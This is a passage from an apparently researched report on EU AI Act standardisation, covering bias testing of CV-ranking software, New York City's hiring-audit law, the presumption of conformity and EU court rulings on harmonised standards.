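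The company can avoid some of this difficulty by limiting what the product does. If it keeps the wording fixed, hides the written assessment and uses only the score, a laboratory can test the software much like any other ranking system. If recruiters can type their own questions, such as "Who would fit in with a young team?", no finite list will cover everything they might ask. A protocol could still require a published set of common and risky questions, but a pass would be weak evidence of how the software handles other questions.

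Standards for the underlying general-purpose models are further off than those for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. But the amended Act requires the ranking company and its model supplier to specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the company needs to comply. The company should use that agreement to require notice of model changes. Otherwise the supplier could change the model, and therefore the ranking, without the company knowing that it has to retest.

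### Retesting after an update

A test result applies to one version of the software. If the company retrains its model, the overall true positive rate may rise while the rate for one group falls. The same can happen without any change to the software, for instance when applicants start using chatbots to write their CVs.

A fixed set of reference CVs makes it easy to compare versions of the software, because each CV serves as its own control, as in the paired test. But engineers who see the results every month will gradually adjust the software to those CVs. Adding fresh CVs that the engineers haven't seen would be safer. The company should also keep old versions working. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants for their simulation but obtained results for only 939, because pymetrics had changed its infrastructure over the years.

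Under the amended Act, the high-risk rules apply to software already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. The ranking company could therefore keep selling an old version, at least to private employers, without running any of these tests for the Act. This gives the company a reason to put off major improvements, including ones that would reduce bias.

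### New York City's fixed metric

New York City already requires a single metric for hiring software. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which makes the impact ratio for women 0.8. If the tool only produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

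The law sets no minimum ratio, but many people judge the results by the four-fifths rule, although a single audit may be too small to support that judgment. In the example, selecting one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.78 and turn a pass into a fail, and the 95% interval around 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. The law doesn't require auditors to report such an interval.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others may have been complying, because the law covers only tools that largely determine a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Two employers can use the same software and only one of them may need an audit. The researchers use the term "null compliance" when an outsider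 can't tell a violation from an exemption.

The published audits also differ in ways that a protocol should have prevented. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. Under the law's definition, the impact ratio cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, generally because auditors had different ideas about which group to use for comparison. Some auditors used invented data, and at least one generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, as the law allows, so an employer could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

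In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. The researchers calculated how much this could affect the impact ratios by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. If 50 people of unknown sex had also applied in the earlier example, the impact ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the people with missing data resembled the known applicants.

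Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The city agency responsible had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

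New York's experience is good evidence that a formula alone does not make a test repeatable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors or a standards body to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. JTC 21 could settle much of this for Europe. But New York had no good protocol, pass mark or active enforcement, so its experience is little guide to whether a fixed metric would work with all three. The published audits also don't show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

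Some of the law's problems would also be smaller in Europe. The AI Act puts the main duties on the provider, which has access to the software and its training data. An employer can't take the ranking software out of the Act's scope by saying that its recruiters also consider other factors.

Europe may do worse on independent checking. Local Law 144 requires an outside auditor and a public summary, and researchers found the faults in the audits because they could read them. The ranking company will test its own software and doesn't have to publish the results. An equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for the documentation, which the amended Act requires in a machine-readable format. That format would have saved Gerchick and colleagues many of the hundreds of hours they spent finding audits and extracting numbers from PDFs and web pages, but it only helps an equality body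 that already has a reason to ask.

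## What presumption of conformity gives a provider

If the ranking company tests its software as a cited standard prescribes, the law presumes that the software meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still act against a system that follows a standard, so the European Commission overstated the benefit when it told the Ombudsman that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". In its answers to common questions, the Commission says more carefully that the presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

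### Article 40 clause by clause

Article 40 grants the presumption in one long sentence, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* reproduces. Nearly every phrase in it limits the benefit.

The presumption applies to systems "in conformity with" a standard, so the company has to actually follow the standard. If a clause requires a test on 1,000 CVs and an inspector finds that the company used 200, the company loses the presumption for whatever that clause covers, even if the inspector hasn't shown that the software is biased.

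The standard's reference must also be published in the Official Journal before the presumption starts. Article 40 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 40 is in the fifth. It will matter little to the ranking company until the company's duties start in December 2027.

The words "or parts thereof" let a provider follow some clauses of a standard and skip others. The provider then has a presumption of conformity only for the requirements covered by the clauses it followed.

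The presumption covers the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter (Articles 8 to 15) and some duties for general-purpose models. Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3, so the wording doesn't clearly support a presumption from EN 18286, the standard written for that article. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation gives providers a new argument for one, because it requires the Commission to request standards that facilitate "presumption of conformity with the requirements or obligations" in Sections 2 and 3. Lawmakers evidently assumed that a standard could give a presumption for Section 3, but they didn't change the sentence that grants the presumption.

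The new standards are meant to help makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, comply with the AI Act and the law on their products at the same time. The rest of Article 40 covers how standards are developed. Under paragraph 2, which RGPD's *Article 40* reproduces, the Commission must issue its requests for standards "without undue delay", and under paragraph 3 the people who write the standards should seek a balanced representation of interests.

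### When a standard covers part of an article

The presumption applies only "to the extent that" the standard covers a requirement. Suppose that by December 2027 the Commission has cited the bias standard but not the one on data sets, and the ranking company follows the bias standard in full. Annex ZA, the table that matches a standard's clauses to legal requirements, is not yet public for either draft, so the coverage below is a guess based on the drafts' published scopes.

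| Duty in Article 10 | Presumption? | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Examine data for bias | Yes, from the bias standard | That it followed the relevant clauses |
| Act on the biases it finds | Yes, from the bias standard | That it followed the relevant clauses |
| Use representative data with as few errors as possible | No | That its CVs meet the requirement, by its own evidence |
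| Use data that suit the place and setting of use | Yes, from Article 42 | That the CVs reflect that place and setting |

Coverage is harder to judge when a standard specifies a procedure but the law requires a result. Article 9 requires an acceptable residual risk, while the draft risk standard has the provider set its own limit. A standard that specifies no acceptable level arguably covers only the duty to have a process. Read literally, however, Article 40 could give a company that follows the clause carefully and allows a gap of 8 percentage points between two groups a presumption that 8 points is acceptable, if Annex ZA matches the clause to the requirement. The narrower reading seems better, because otherwise the company's own choice of limit would create a presumption that it had chosen well. The Commission could remove the doubt by citing the standard with a restriction.

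### How an authority can rebut the presumption

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system if it has "sufficient reason" to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. A complaint with some figures from an equality body might be enough to start an evaluation. The evaluation covers all the Act's requirements, not only the one in the complaint.

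A national authority would normally supervise the ranking company. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office would supervise it instead if the company, or another firm in the same group, had also developed the general-purpose model inside the product.

If a company followed a standard that covers the requirement in dispute, the authority has to show that the software breaches the Act anyway. The Act doesn't specify how strong the authority's evidence must be. If the company departed from the standard, or the standard doesn't cover the requirement, the authority has no presumption to rebut and the company has to prove compliance itself.

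Suppose a cited standard requires only that providers compare women with men, and Annex ZA matches that clause to the whole duty to examine data for bias. The ranking company's software finds 80% of suitable women and 79% of suitable men, so it passes. The authority then tests 1,000 suitable applicants over 55 and 1,000 younger ones. The software finds 62% of the older group and 81% of the younger, a gap of 19 points with a 95% interval from about 15 to 23. The company never compared age groups, so it breached its duty to look for such biases.

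The Act allows for such a case. Under Article 79, an authority that restricts a system must tell the Commission and the other member states why the system doesn't comply, and one of the listed causes is "shortcomings in the harmonised standards" (ai-act-law.eu). The company therefore can't defend itself simply by pointing out that the mistake was in the standard.

Once it finds a breach, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the software within at most 15 working days. That may be enough time to turn off a feature, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it on thousands of CVs. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban or restrict the software on its national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, and if nobody does, the measure counts as justified under the Act.

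If someone objects to a national measure, the Commission decides whether to support it. If it does, and finds that a faulty standard caused the breach, it must open the procedure for objections to that standard, according to ai-act-law.eu's text of Article 81. A rejected applicant can't object to a standard directly but can complain to a market surveillance authority. In theory, a single complaint could lead to the standard losing its citation, but only if the authority persisted and governments disagreed.

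### Systems that comply and still cause harm

If a high-risk system complies with the AI Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, Article 82 obliges the national authority to require measures that remove the risk. The authority must first consult the public body responsible for the rights in question, which for hiring would usually be an equality body. The provider must make the correction throughout the EU, and the Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified.

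Suppose every hospital in a region uses the ranking software. Each hospital's results are within the limits, but the same few nurses come near the bottom of every list because of a quirk in how the software reads foreign diplomas. A standard that tests one vacancy at a time wouldn't detect this. The authority could accept that the software complies and still order the company to fix the quirk.

Under Article 82, even full compliance doesn't guarantee that a company can keep selling its product unchanged. Authorities will probably use it rarely, because Article 9 already requires acceptable residual risk, and a system dangerous enough for Article 82 will often breach Article 9 too. Article 82 is useful in practice because it lets an authority have a harmful system corrected without first winning an argument about the standard. The company would presumably avoid a fine for the original fault,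 since it broke no rule.

### Providers without a cited standard

Under the amended Article 11, a provider's technical documentation must "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies", whether or not the provider follows cited standards. A provider that follows them can rely on them for much of the explanation. One that does not has to prove compliance from scratch, and Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solutions it chose and list any other standards it used.

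An uncited standard gives no presumption, whether it is a draft, a finished European standard awaiting citation or an international one, but following it can still produce useful evidence. If the ranking company follows ISO/IEC TS 12791, the international specification on unwanted bias, it will have documented its tolerances and test results, which an authority can compare with Article 10. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is weaker evidence because it mostly concerns how the company manages AI and shows little about how the software ranks people over 55.

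Article 8 also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a published standard helps show what that is. A provider that doesn't use a well-known method from an uncited standard may have to explain why its own method is as good.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in seven of the eight listed areas, including employment, assess themselves, whether or not they follow the standards. The ranking company checks its quality system against Article 17, examines its own documentation and confirms that it developed the software as the documentation describes.

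Biometrics is the exception. It includes systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical features or infer their emotions, unless the Act bans them. A biometric provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications can choose to assess itself or use a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised. It must use a notified body if it applied only part of the standard, or if no standards or common specifications exist. If the Commission cited the standard with a restriction, the notified body only has to examine the restricted part.

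| System | Cited standards applied in full | Applied in part or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric | Provider chooses self-assessment or a notified body | Notified body |
| Other listed uses, including hiring | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| AI in regulated products | Procedure in the product law | Procedure in the product law, without any self-assessment option that depends on standards |

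The delay in the standards is therefore worse for biometric providers than for others. If it continues until December 2027, they will all need a notified body. They may have trouble finding one, since member states have been slow to prepare for conformity assessment.

The Digital Omnibus changed the rules for regulated products but not those for listed uses. The assessment of a regulated product now has to include the provider's quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies all the relevant standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications covering every requirement in Section 2. The amendment also clarifies that a manufacturer doesn't have to use an outside body just because its product contains high-risk AI.

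The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that a continuously learning system makes don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

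### Special presumptions in Article 42

Some presumptions don't depend on harmonised standards. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, the law presumes that a system's data suits the place and setting of use if the provider trained and tested the system on data reflecting that setting. The ranking company could meet this condition for a product sold in Portugal by using Portuguese CVs and hiring records. The rule is nearly circular, since the condition restates most of the requirement, but the company doesn't have to argue separately that its data is suitable. The presumption covers only Article 10(4). Portuguese records in which employers passed over older applicants would meet the condition and still be biased.

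The article's other presumptions concern cybersecurity, so they don't help the company show that its ranking is fair. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme gives a presumption for the part of Article 15 it covers, once the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. Under a paragraph added in 2026, the AI Act "deems" a product to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for digital products. "Deemed" may be stronger than "presumed", because it doesn't obviously allow rebuttal.

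### Common specifications

If standards are not delivered, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The Act's preamble describes them as an "exceptional fall back solution", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the European Commission's *Article 41* sets strict conditions for adopting them.

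The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- No standards organisation accepted the request.
- The standards missed their deadline.
- They don't deal adequately with fundamental rights.
- They don't comply with the request.

In addition, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so the Commission can show a failure in the standardisation process. It is harder to show that no reference is expected within a reasonable period while catalogues still list the risk management and logging standards for the spring of 2027. The preamble also asks the Commission to consider whether a standard is late because it is technically complex, as the bias standard is.

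To adopt a common specification, the Commission has to consult the Act's advisory forum, on which CEN and CENELEC have seats, and member states vote on the text. When the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specification. Until then, a provider that doesn't follow the specification has to justify that its own solution is "at least equivalent". This is harder than ignoring a harmonised standard, because the provider has to match the specification's level as well as meet the Act's general wording. If a specification allowed a gap of 5 points, a provider that allowed 8 would struggle to show that its method was equivalent.

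In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications "at this stage". It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to produce but gives no presumption of conformity. It still has some value to a company, because under the Act member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account in enforcement, and an authority would find it awkward to fine a company for following them.

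For limits on bias, a common specification would have one clear advantage over a standard. A public authority, rather than a private committee or each provider, would choose the limits, subject to a vote by governments. But the Commission would face the same technical difficulties as JTC 21, with less time and probably fewer experts.

### The dispute over Omnibus IV

Outside the AI Act, the Commission wants to use common specifications more widely. Ten product laws already provided for them in 2025, according to Kommerskollegium, when the Commission proposed extending them to sixteen more laws in its Omnibus IV package. The Commission argued that companies without a usable standard often have to pay for an outside assessment, and that a copyright dispute had stopped the supply of harmonised standards based on ISO and IEC texts since March 2024.

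Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, objects that the proposal is vague about the conditions for common specifications and doesn't explicitly require the Commission to consider harmonised standards first. The Commission could then use common specifications as a substitute for standards instead of a last resort. The board also finds it unclear who would help draft the specifications and whether they would stay consistent with international standards. It wanted the Commission to coordinate the package with the revision of the Standardisation Regulation, which came out more than a year later.

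The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that Parliament and the Council had both settled their negotiating positions by March 2026. The regulation, one half of the Omnibus IV package, would amend laws on products such as machinery, batteries and gas appliances. Omnibus IV doesn't amend the AI Act. The criticism of vague conditions fits Article 41 of the Act poorly. The criticism about participation fits better, because Article 41 requires the Commission to consult the advisory forum but doesn't require a public enquiry.

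Until machinery has its own standards or common specifications for high-risk AI, a machine that follows the AI Act's standards or specifications will have a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation as well.

### What the presumption does not cover

The presumption covers only requirements in the AI Act. A rejected applicant who sues for discrimination relies on other laws, and usually sues the employer. Under the EU's equality directives, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. This is the reverse of Article 40, which presumes that a provider following the standard complies. The employer can offer the software provider's test results as evidence, but a court can find that the software's ranking put older applicants at an unjustified disadvantage even if the software passed every test in the standard.

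Equality bodies also keep their powers under other laws. The preamble to the 2026 amendment confirms that they can still demand information directly from companies where national or EU law allows it.

Data protection law also applies separately. If the bias standard calls for comparing ethnic groups, following the standard doesn't make it lawful to collect data on ethnicity. The company still has to meet the conditions in Article 4a and the GDPR, and a data protection authority can investigate even if the market surveillance authority is satisfied.

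The presumption also doesn't determine who is liable for damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can avoid liability if a defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but this defence probably doesn't extend to complying with a voluntary standard. The directive mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it matters more to someone hurt by a medical device than to the nurse in 80th place, who lost the chance of a job.

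### The ranking company in three cases

Suppose the Commission has cited a bias standard that compares the share of suitable applicants software identifies in each age group. Software passes if the measured gap between any two groups is at most 5 percentage points in a test with at least 250 suitable applicants per group. In March 2028 an equality body complains that a company's software disadvantages people over 55. When the company tested the software on 250 suitable applicants from each group, it identified 82% of the younger applicants and 78% of the older ones. The measured gap is 4 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points in favour of the older group to 11 points against it.

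If the company followed the standard in full, it is presumed to conform and can wait for the authority to prove otherwise, which could be difficult. If the true gap is 7 points, the authority would need roughly 6,500 suitable applicants per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap exceeds 5 points. An authority with a small budget might prefer to use Article 82 or look for a clause the company didn't follow.

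Suppose instead that the company followed the standard's clauses on sex but not those on age, because it had no dates of birth. It keeps its presumption of conformity for the comparison of women and men if Annex ZA lists the clauses on sex separately from those on age. For age, it has to produce other evidence, such as a test that estimates age from the year an applicant left school. If an authority found the estimates unreliable, it could conclude without testing the software that the company had not demonstrated compliance.

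A company that didn't use the standard has to prove everything, so the same test with 250 people per group would count against it. The interval includes gaps of up to 11 points, so the company can't show that the real gap is acceptable. If it had instead tested 5,000 suitable applicants per group and measured a gap of 1 point, the interval would run from about half a point in favour of the older group to 2.5 points against it. That is much stronger evidence of fair treatment than a pass under this standard, although the company would have to pay for the larger test and persuade the authority that its method was sound.

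## The legal status of harmonised standards in the EU courts

A private committee writes a harmonised standard, national bodies sell it, and no provider has to follow it. But once the Commission has cited the standard, an authority that wants to act against a provider that follows it may have to disprove a presumption that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether such a standard is a private manual, which its owner can charge for and courts have little reason to review, or law, which people should be able to read free of charge and challenge. Since 2016 the EU Court of Justice has increasingly treated harmonised standards as law, though it has never struck one down.

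### James Elliott Construction (2016)

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin and used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. Elliott paid about €1.5 million for repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. The stone was supposed to meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, EN 13242, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice, in case C-613/14, what the standard required and whether the Court could interpret it.

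The Court ruled that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. A private organisation had written the text, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, to put an EU directive into practice.

The standard had little bearing on Elliott's contract. The Court held that the presumption of conformity existed to let products circulate in the EU and did not determine whether the stone was good enough under Irish sales law. An employer could likewise win a suit against the ranking company over poor software, even if the software had passed every test in a cited standard.

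The ruling matters more for disputes about wording. Suppose a cited clause requires a test on "suitable applicants", and a company and an authority disagree about whether this includes people no employer interviewed. A national court can now ask the Court of Justice to interpret the clause, and the Court's answer applies throughout the EU, even if JTC 21 meant something else. In the 2017 *Anstar* case, the Court interpreted a standard on structural steel to decide whether the standard covered fastenings set in concrete.

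### Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd (2022)

EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires manufacturers to measure them by methods in ISO standards. Under these methods, a machine smokes the cigarette. Tiny holes in the filter let in air, which dilutes the smoke, but smokers partly cover the holes with their fingers and lips, so they inhale more than the machine measures. Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, asked the Dutch product safety authority to take cigarettes with these filters off the market. The authority refused, and the foundation went to court.

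In case C-160/20, the Court of Justice accepted that EU law may refer to ISO standards. But *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the future of European standardisation, explains that where a law makes a standard compulsory, the standard binds the public only if it appears in the Official Journal. The ISO methods in this case had not been published there, so the authority could not rely on them against the foundation. Tobacco companies were in a different position because they could get the official text through their national standards bodies.

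The AI Act does not make its standards compulsory, so the ruling does not apply to them directly. It would apply if a later EU law required, for example, all public employers to buy software tested under the bias standard. Common specifications avoid the problem because the Commission adopts them as legal acts and publishes them in full.

The nurse in 80th place might still try the foundation's argument. If she complained about the software and the authority replied that it had passed the standard's tests, her lawyer could object that the Official Journal contains only the standard's number and title. The argument would be weaker than in the tobacco case, because the authority is free to look beyond the standard and the nurse can ask the Commission for the text, a right established in a case about toys.

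### Public.Resource.Org (2024)

In 2018 two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask the Commission for four harmonised standards. Three were from the same toy series as the cylinder test, and the fourth concerned nickel in items such as jewellery. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in 2021.

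The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards form part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law is. It also noted that anyone challenging the presumption of conformity must show that the product fails the standard or that the standard is deficient. An equality body, for example, could hardly show either without reading the standard.

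The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had gone further and proposed that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection. In *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), CEN and CENELEC welcomed the Court's decision not to follow her. Fortuna reports for Euronews, in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc’s standards bodies' funding*, that they also maintain that people who obtain a standard this way may still need permission to reproduce or use it. If they are right, the ranking company's engineer can read the bias standard free of charge, but the company may have to buy a licence before it copies the clauses into its own test manual.

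Free access can also be slow and incomplete. A European Commission decision (2025) describes an applicant who complained on 29 July 2024 after receiving no answer within the legal time limit. The Commission replied on 13 November with a link that works only for people with an EU Login account. For one of the standards, on environmental labels, it had no full English text to disclose, only the cover and foreword.

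The right covers adopted standards that the Commission has cited. The European Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the ruling does not give access to drafts. Of the main AI standards, people can therefore use the right to obtain EN 18286, on quality management, but not yet the ones on risk or bias. It is also unclear whether the right extends to documents that a cited standard incorporates. The logging draft takes some of its requirements from an international standard, so a company might be able to read some of the rules for free but have to buy the international standard to read the rest.

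### ISO and IEC's action against the Commission

ISO and IEC want to keep their own texts out of the 2024 ruling. Many harmonised standards reproduce international ones, and in September 2024 the Commission decided to disclose those as well. The two organisations asked the General Court to annul that decision in case T-631/24. The General Court's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) summarises their arguments:

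- The 2024 ruling concerned harmonised standards, and the Commission never assessed whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international ones.
- Disclosure damages ISO and IEC's commercial interests and the EU's international relations, and conflicts with world trade agreements.
- The Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation, and gave access to people anywhere in the world, including those to whom EU law does not apply.
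- It did not consult them first, although the rules on access to documents generally require this.

The argument about the scope of the ruling is not very convincing for an international text that the Commission has cited as a European standard. The text gives a toy maker the same presumption of conformity as any other harmonised standard, and anyone who wants to challenge that presumption has the same need to read it. ISO and IEC's complaints about consultation and worldwide access may be stronger, since the Commission could have complied with the ruling and still consulted them first or limited access to people in the EU.

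The General Court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. The copyright dispute has already interrupted the supply of harmonised standards based on ISO and IEC texts. This is awkward for JTC 21, which had planned to save time by using international work on subjects such as logging. If ISO and IEC win, they may be more willing to share their texts, but companies may have to pay to read them.

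### Closer checks, slower citation and lost sales

The Court accepted standards as part of EU law partly because the Commission supervises them, so the Commission had to show that it does. After *James Elliott*, the Commission rewrote its template for standardisation requests, gave its officials guidance on checking standards before citation, and moved the references to the L series of the Official Journal, where they appear in formal decisions that are easier to challenge in court. It also lists the Vademecum, its handbook on standardisation, among the improvements that followed the ruling, although the edition it cites dates from 2015, a year before the judgment.

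The Commission has been less clear about how much responsibility it accepts. When the European Ombudsman opened her inquiry into the AI standards (Anjinho, 2025), she asked how the Commission could deny responsibility for them when the Court expected "detailed monitoring". The Commission answered that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting, but was "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". In November 2026 she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She was assessing the procedure, and the Commission had cited only one AI standard by then.

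Industry groups complain that closer checks have slowed citation. EN 18286, the first AI standard, was cited only three months after its adoption, which does not by itself support the complaint. But Commission officials had been reading JTC 21's drafts since early 2025, so some of the checking that used to delay citation now delays the drafts instead. The committee had to rewrite the cybersecurity standard after such a review, and for a company waiting for that standard, a delay in drafting has much the same effect as a delay in citation.

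Free access threatens part of the standards bodies' income from sales. Michael Veale, a professor at University College London, told Fortuna that buying all the standards a law refers to can cost hundreds of euros. The applicants' lawyers predicted a "full reset" of the European system, which may be an exaggeration as long as copyright survives. A ten-person company that only wants to read a standard may stop buying it, while a large manufacturer that needs to copy it into its internal systems will probably still pay. The free repositories in the Commission's October 2026 proposal would put more sales income at risk. Adach lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that led to the proposal.

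### The Meroni argument

Some lawyers argue that the whole system breaches the EU treaties because it gives public power to private bodies. They rely on a case from 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two organisations under Belgian private law run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy on scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. The Court ruled that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive tasks whose performance it could check against objective criteria, not a wide discretion that amounted to making policy. The private organisations also had to meet the duties that applied to the High Authority itself, such as giving reasons.

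A limit on bias is harder to fit within these constraints than a standard on logging. If JTC 21 decided that software's rate of identifying suitable applicants may be 5 percentage points lower for older people than for younger people, it would be choosing how much disadvantage older people must accept. The AI Act contains no figure or formula from which the committee could derive that number, and the committee, unlike a public authority, would not have to give reasons for it.

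Defenders of the system reply that it involves no delegation, because CEN and CENELEC write a voluntary document and the Commission, a public institution that answers to the courts, decides whether to give it legal effect. The Court's emphasis on the Commission's control in *James Elliott* supports this reply. The Court has also relaxed the Meroni rule. In 2014 it let an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, ban certain financial trades in emergencies, because the law set detailed conditions and courts could review the agency's decisions. That ruling helps CEN and CENELEC only a little, because the agency is a public body created by EU law.

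The reply to the Meroni argument is only as strong as the Commission's control over the standards, and the Commission says it has no power over their substance. Leaving the substance to a committee is harmless for a thread size or a plug, but a bias limit is itself a policy choice. If the Commission checked only the procedure and the references to the Act, it would leave that choice to the committee. The Meroni argument would be much weaker if the Commission seriously examined why the limit was 5 points rather than 3 and published its reasons.

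The draft risk standard avoids the problem because it sets no acceptable level of risk. JTC 21 therefore makes no policy choice, and the Act itself requires providers to reach an acceptable level. A court would probably reject a Meroni challenge to the AI standards as they stand. A fixed limit on discrimination would be harder to defend if the Commission cited it without giving reasons.

### Is the choice really voluntary?

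The Court has previously considered the practical effect of a voluntary standard. Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes and sold them in Germany with a certificate from DVGW, a private German association. DVGW then added a test in which the seals had to withstand water at 110°C for 3,000 hours, and withdrew the certificate. Fra.bo could legally sell its fittings without a certificate, but hardly anyone would buy them, partly because German law presumed that certified fittings were compliant. The Court ruled in 2012 that the EU's rules on free movement of goods applied to DVGW because it effectively controlled access to the market.

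In *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court recognised that proving compliance without a harmonised standard can be difficult or even impossible because of the administrative burden and the cost.

The ranking company has more freedom than Fra.bo had. It assesses its own software whether or not it follows a standard, and no outside body can refuse it a certificate. But it lacks money, and if it has ten employees, it will struggle to design its own bias test, gather thousands of CVs and pay a lawyer to explain why the result satisfies Article 10. A rival that follows the standard has much of that explanation ready. Customers may also push the company towards the standard. A hospital's purchasing department, for example, can easily ask for a standard by number but would need an expert to judge a home-made alternative.

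The standard is legally voluntary for this company but close to compulsory in practice, mainly because of cost. A small provider of biometric software is under more pressure, because without the standard it also has to pay a notified body. If the standards on risk and bias are still missing in December 2027, both companies will have to work out their own solutions.

The word also describes only the provider's position, since the nurse did not choose the standard and cannot opt out of it. If the provider follows the standard and an authority therefore declines to investigate, she bears the consequences.

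### Could a court review a clause on bias or risk?

Suppose the Commission cites a bias standard with the 5-point limit, and a group representing older workers believes the limit permits age discrimination, which Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits. The Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, but it does not apply directly to CEN or CENELEC. In *James Elliott*, the Court established only that it can interpret a standard, and left open whether it can declare one invalid.

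The group would therefore do better to challenge the Commission's decision to cite the standard. If the Court annulled that decision, the standard would still exist, but it would no longer give a presumption of conformity. There are several ways to bring such a case.

| Who | Route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A member state, Parliament or the Council | Direct action in the EU courts | A deadline of about two months |
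| The ranking company or a competitor | Direct action in the EU courts | Showing that the citation directly affects its legal position |
| A provider whose software an authority has restricted | National court, which can refer the question | The standard's validity must matter to the outcome |
| A rejected applicant or campaign group | National court, for example after an authority refuses to act | National rules on who may sue |

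The deadline for a direct action over EN 18286 is early January 2027. A government that misses it can still make a formal objection to the standard and then sue over the Commission's answer. Germany did this over standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces, arguing that they did not properly address emissions of dangerous substances. It lost in the General Court in 2019 and on appeal in 2020.

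The group for older workers would almost certainly have to go through a national court. It could ask the market surveillance authority to act against the software, as the Dutch foundation did with cigarettes, and sue if the authority refused. The national judge could not declare the Commission's decision invalid but could refer the question of its validity to the Court of Justice. This route is slow and depends on national law, but it has worked. A case that the consumer organisation Test-Achats started in Belgium's Constitutional Court led the Court of Justice in 2011 to strike down a provision of an EU directive that let insurers charge men and women different premiums indefinitely if statistics supported the difference. The Court found the provision incompatible with the Charter.

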